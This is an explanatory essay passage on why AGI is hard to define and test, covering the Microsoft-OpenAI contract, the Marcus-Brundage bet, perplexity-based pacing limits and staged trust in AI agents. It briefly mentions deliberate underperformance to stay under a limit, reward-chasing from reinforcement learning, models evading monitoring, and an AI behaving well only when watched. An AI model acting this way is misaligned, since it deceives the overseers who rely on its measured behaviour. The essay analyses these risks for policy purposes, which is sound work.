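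A panel was better than letting the company that stood to gain decide. But the companies published no definition, criteria or list of members, as The Decoder complained a week later in *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement in February 2026 that the "contractual definition of AGI" had not changed, so a definition existed, but outsiders could not tell whether it was still based on the $100 billion figure.

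The panel clause lasted six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that the new deal has no panel and no duty to announce AGI. The immediate reason for renegotiating was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. The companies replaced AGI with a date in the contract, so they never had to agree in public on what AGI was. If they had kept the clause until September, Brockman's personal opinion that AGI had arrived might have started a costly dispute.

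Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if, for example, a hurricane strikes. The vague terms of early bonds led to long disputes, so newer ones tend to use triggers that anyone can observe, such as wind speed at a particular place. These triggers prevent arguments about whether they have been met, but they can miss the harm the bond is meant to cover. In July 2024, Hurricane Beryl badly damaged parts of Jamaica, but the country's $150 million catastrophe bond paid nothing because the air pressure had not fallen far enough. A benchmark score used as the trigger in an AGI contract could fail in the same way.

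Reuters' other example is the sale of biotech companies, where part of the price may depend on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug. The parties can rely on the FDA, which already has staff, procedures and the power to demand trials. No such regulator exists for AGI, though contracts may still need one. Part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI could also reportedly depend on the company achieving AGI or going public.

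### Ten tasks and a $20,000 bet

In December 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks in the bet. Four are within reach of ordinary adults: following a new film, answering questions about a new novel, writing short biographies without inventing facts, and learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours. Two require expertise: writing persuasive legal briefs without imaginary cases, and writing over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. The last four are writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, making a Nobel-calibre discovery, and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

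If AI can do eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. At those odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. In an early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave him a 17% chance.

There is no official score yet. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's prediction that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Some of the tasks look much easier now. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence on the video-game task, although the games in ARC-AGI-3 are simpler than most commercial ones. The AGI Society notes that OpenAI has announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model produced the proof, and Astra then helped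 to formalise and verify it. The proof is relevant to the ninth and tenth tasks, but the judges will have to decide whether it counts as a "Nobel-caliber" scientific discovery, since there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics.

The outcome of other tasks may depend on a single word. The AI-written versions of gotree that passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests are excellent by most standards, but they are not "bug-free". The bet's tenth task originally specified "arbitrary" proofs. A later clarification suggests testing 20 papers from different areas and requiring success on all of them. If the 20 were a random sample, a perfect result would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

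Marcus and Brundage agree that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Fewer than eight would be weaker evidence against it, because a system must complete at least two of the four hardest tasks to reach eight, and very few people could complete even one of those. None of the ten tasks involves directing an organisation, so a win for Brundage would not show that AI can do executive tasks.

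Marcus and Brundage fixed the criteria for their bet in advance, so they can't easily change them as AI improves, though their judges have broad discretion. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a friend of the writer argues that people change the standard whenever AI improves, and that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike.

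### The wording of a forecast

Metaculus has two well-known questions about AGI that date from 2020. As originally worded, the easier one asks when a single system will pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The system must have trained on fewer than ten SAT exams. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than that, so it could fail to qualify. The Loebner Prize contest has also ended.

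The harder question adds requirements such as assembling a model car with robotic equipment, which a system could fail because the equipment is poor. It also requires a score of at least 75% in every MMLU subject and an average of 90%. In 2024, Aryo Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions they checked, so a system with perfect knowledge of virology might score below 75%.

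Such details can matter more to a forecast than beliefs about AI. An Astral Codex Ten reader answering a contest question about AI-created songs gave estimates from 5% to 80%, depending on what counted as AI-created. Precise wording reduces this problem but makes it more likely that a system will satisfy the wording without doing what the question was meant to test.

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge designs several days of remote work, such as training as a call centre operator and then taking calls with continuing feedback. A system or a skilled professional gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software. The system passes if it does the work as well as the professional. The judge does not reveal the work beforehand, so developers cannot tune a model to it as they can to a fixed benchmark.

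This is a good way to test whether a system can learn a job, but passing once would be evidence about only that job. Judges would have to sample many jobs to draw a broader conclusion. At GDPval's average rate of $54 an hour, hiring one professional for each of 300 five-day tests would cost about $650,000, plus the judges' time, which a large company could afford. The tests' length is a more serious limit, because a judge would learn very little from five days about whether a system made good decisions as a chief executive.

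### Perplexity as a limit

Governments and AI companies may need rules that apply before a system does any harm, and OpenAI has suggested basing them on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that actually come next,

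perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of models on the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 50%, but doesn't know what they will be.

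He proposed that developers agree not to cross a limit until people can better understand and monitor AI. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

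Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the reinforcement learning that follows. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

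| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

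Kaplan's second objection is that developers can shift the number. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), they can do this by changing how they set up training or format the evaluation. How the text is divided into tokens also matters. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, a loss of 0.90 per token for the first corresponds to 1.125 for the second. A developer who wants to keep going under a limit like this one has a reason to make the model look worse, whereas on most benchmarks developers want to look good.

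Finally, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous because flawed exercises can teach a model to chase scores. He would combine several measures, including capability tests after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors inside the companies. He and Pachocki disagree less than it seems, since Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". OpenAI has also begun to admit outside assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, including METR, and sets rules on conflicts of interest and publication, so outsiders know more about these assessors than they learned about the AGI panel.

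### Doing without a verdict

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AGI is not a milestone. When the Manhattan Project exploded a nuclear weapon, its success was obvious and the consequences were immediate. By contrast, a company that announces AGI gives employers and governments no particular reason to act that day. The economic effects come later, as businesses reorganise their work around the technology, a process that took decades with electricity.

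The history of the Microsoft contract supports this argument, because both companies found it easier to plan once they had removed AGI from the contract. The argument is weaker for dangers that do not depend on wide adoption. A model that is very good at breaking into computer networks could do serious damage soon after its developer finishes it, even if hardly any businesses have adopted it.

Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud". The term usefully indicated a general direction when AI was far from meeting any definition, but today's systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others. She suggests naming specific developments instead, such as fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as people, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

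This would prevent many pointless arguments, but some of her milestones are easier to test than others. Companies can at least estimate how much of their research AI does, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing that estimate. But a test of whether AI is as adaptable as people would face nearly all the difficulties of a test for AGI. Even narrow predictions can depend on a judge's taste. One in *hurtling through 2026* requires AI to write a text adventure that the author considers as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*, a favourite in the genre.

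Contracts, laws and safety plans still need triggers fixed in advance. If a company decides what counts as dangerous only after building a model, it will decide when it has the most to lose by stopping. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that if nobody works out the details of slowing AI development now, policymakers will adopt a flawed version later. A date like 2030 works for royalties, but a safety rule has to depend on what systems can do. For example, a law could require extra security for any model that breaks into a specified test network, without anyone having to decide whether the model is AGI.

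### Widening a system's duties

An employer can also give a system small duties first and add larger ones as results accumulate. Suppose a shop owner checks every order that an AI agent proposes, at 100 orders a week. After three weeks without a serious mistake, she lets it place orders of up to $500 by itself. If future orders are like the first 300, its rate of serious mistakes is probably below 1%, and she can expect to lose no more than $5 per order on average.

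The 300 orders validate this agent, with its present harness, for this kind of order, but they would be weak evidence about decisions worth $50,000, such as opening a second shop. Firms have the same problem when they promote people. Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue (2019) found that American firms tended to promote their best salespeople to manager, and that better salespeople made worse managers. An AI system might also behave well only while it can tell that somebody is checking.

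Each stage therefore needs its own evidence, which takes longer to collect as the decisions become larger and rarer. If the owner makes one $50,000 decision a month, 300 of them will take 25 years. A model that stays in service for 14 months would make only 14. Even if all 14 turned out well and she knew this at once, the model's failure rate could still be as high as 19%, with an expected loss of nearly $10,000 per decision.

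She may reasonably accept that risk, as boards do when they appoint people. Staged trust limits the damage a mistake can do while she learns whether the agent is reliable, provided she can take the duty back. She can stop the agent from ordering stock within a minute, but she'll still owe the rent on any ten-year lease it has signed.
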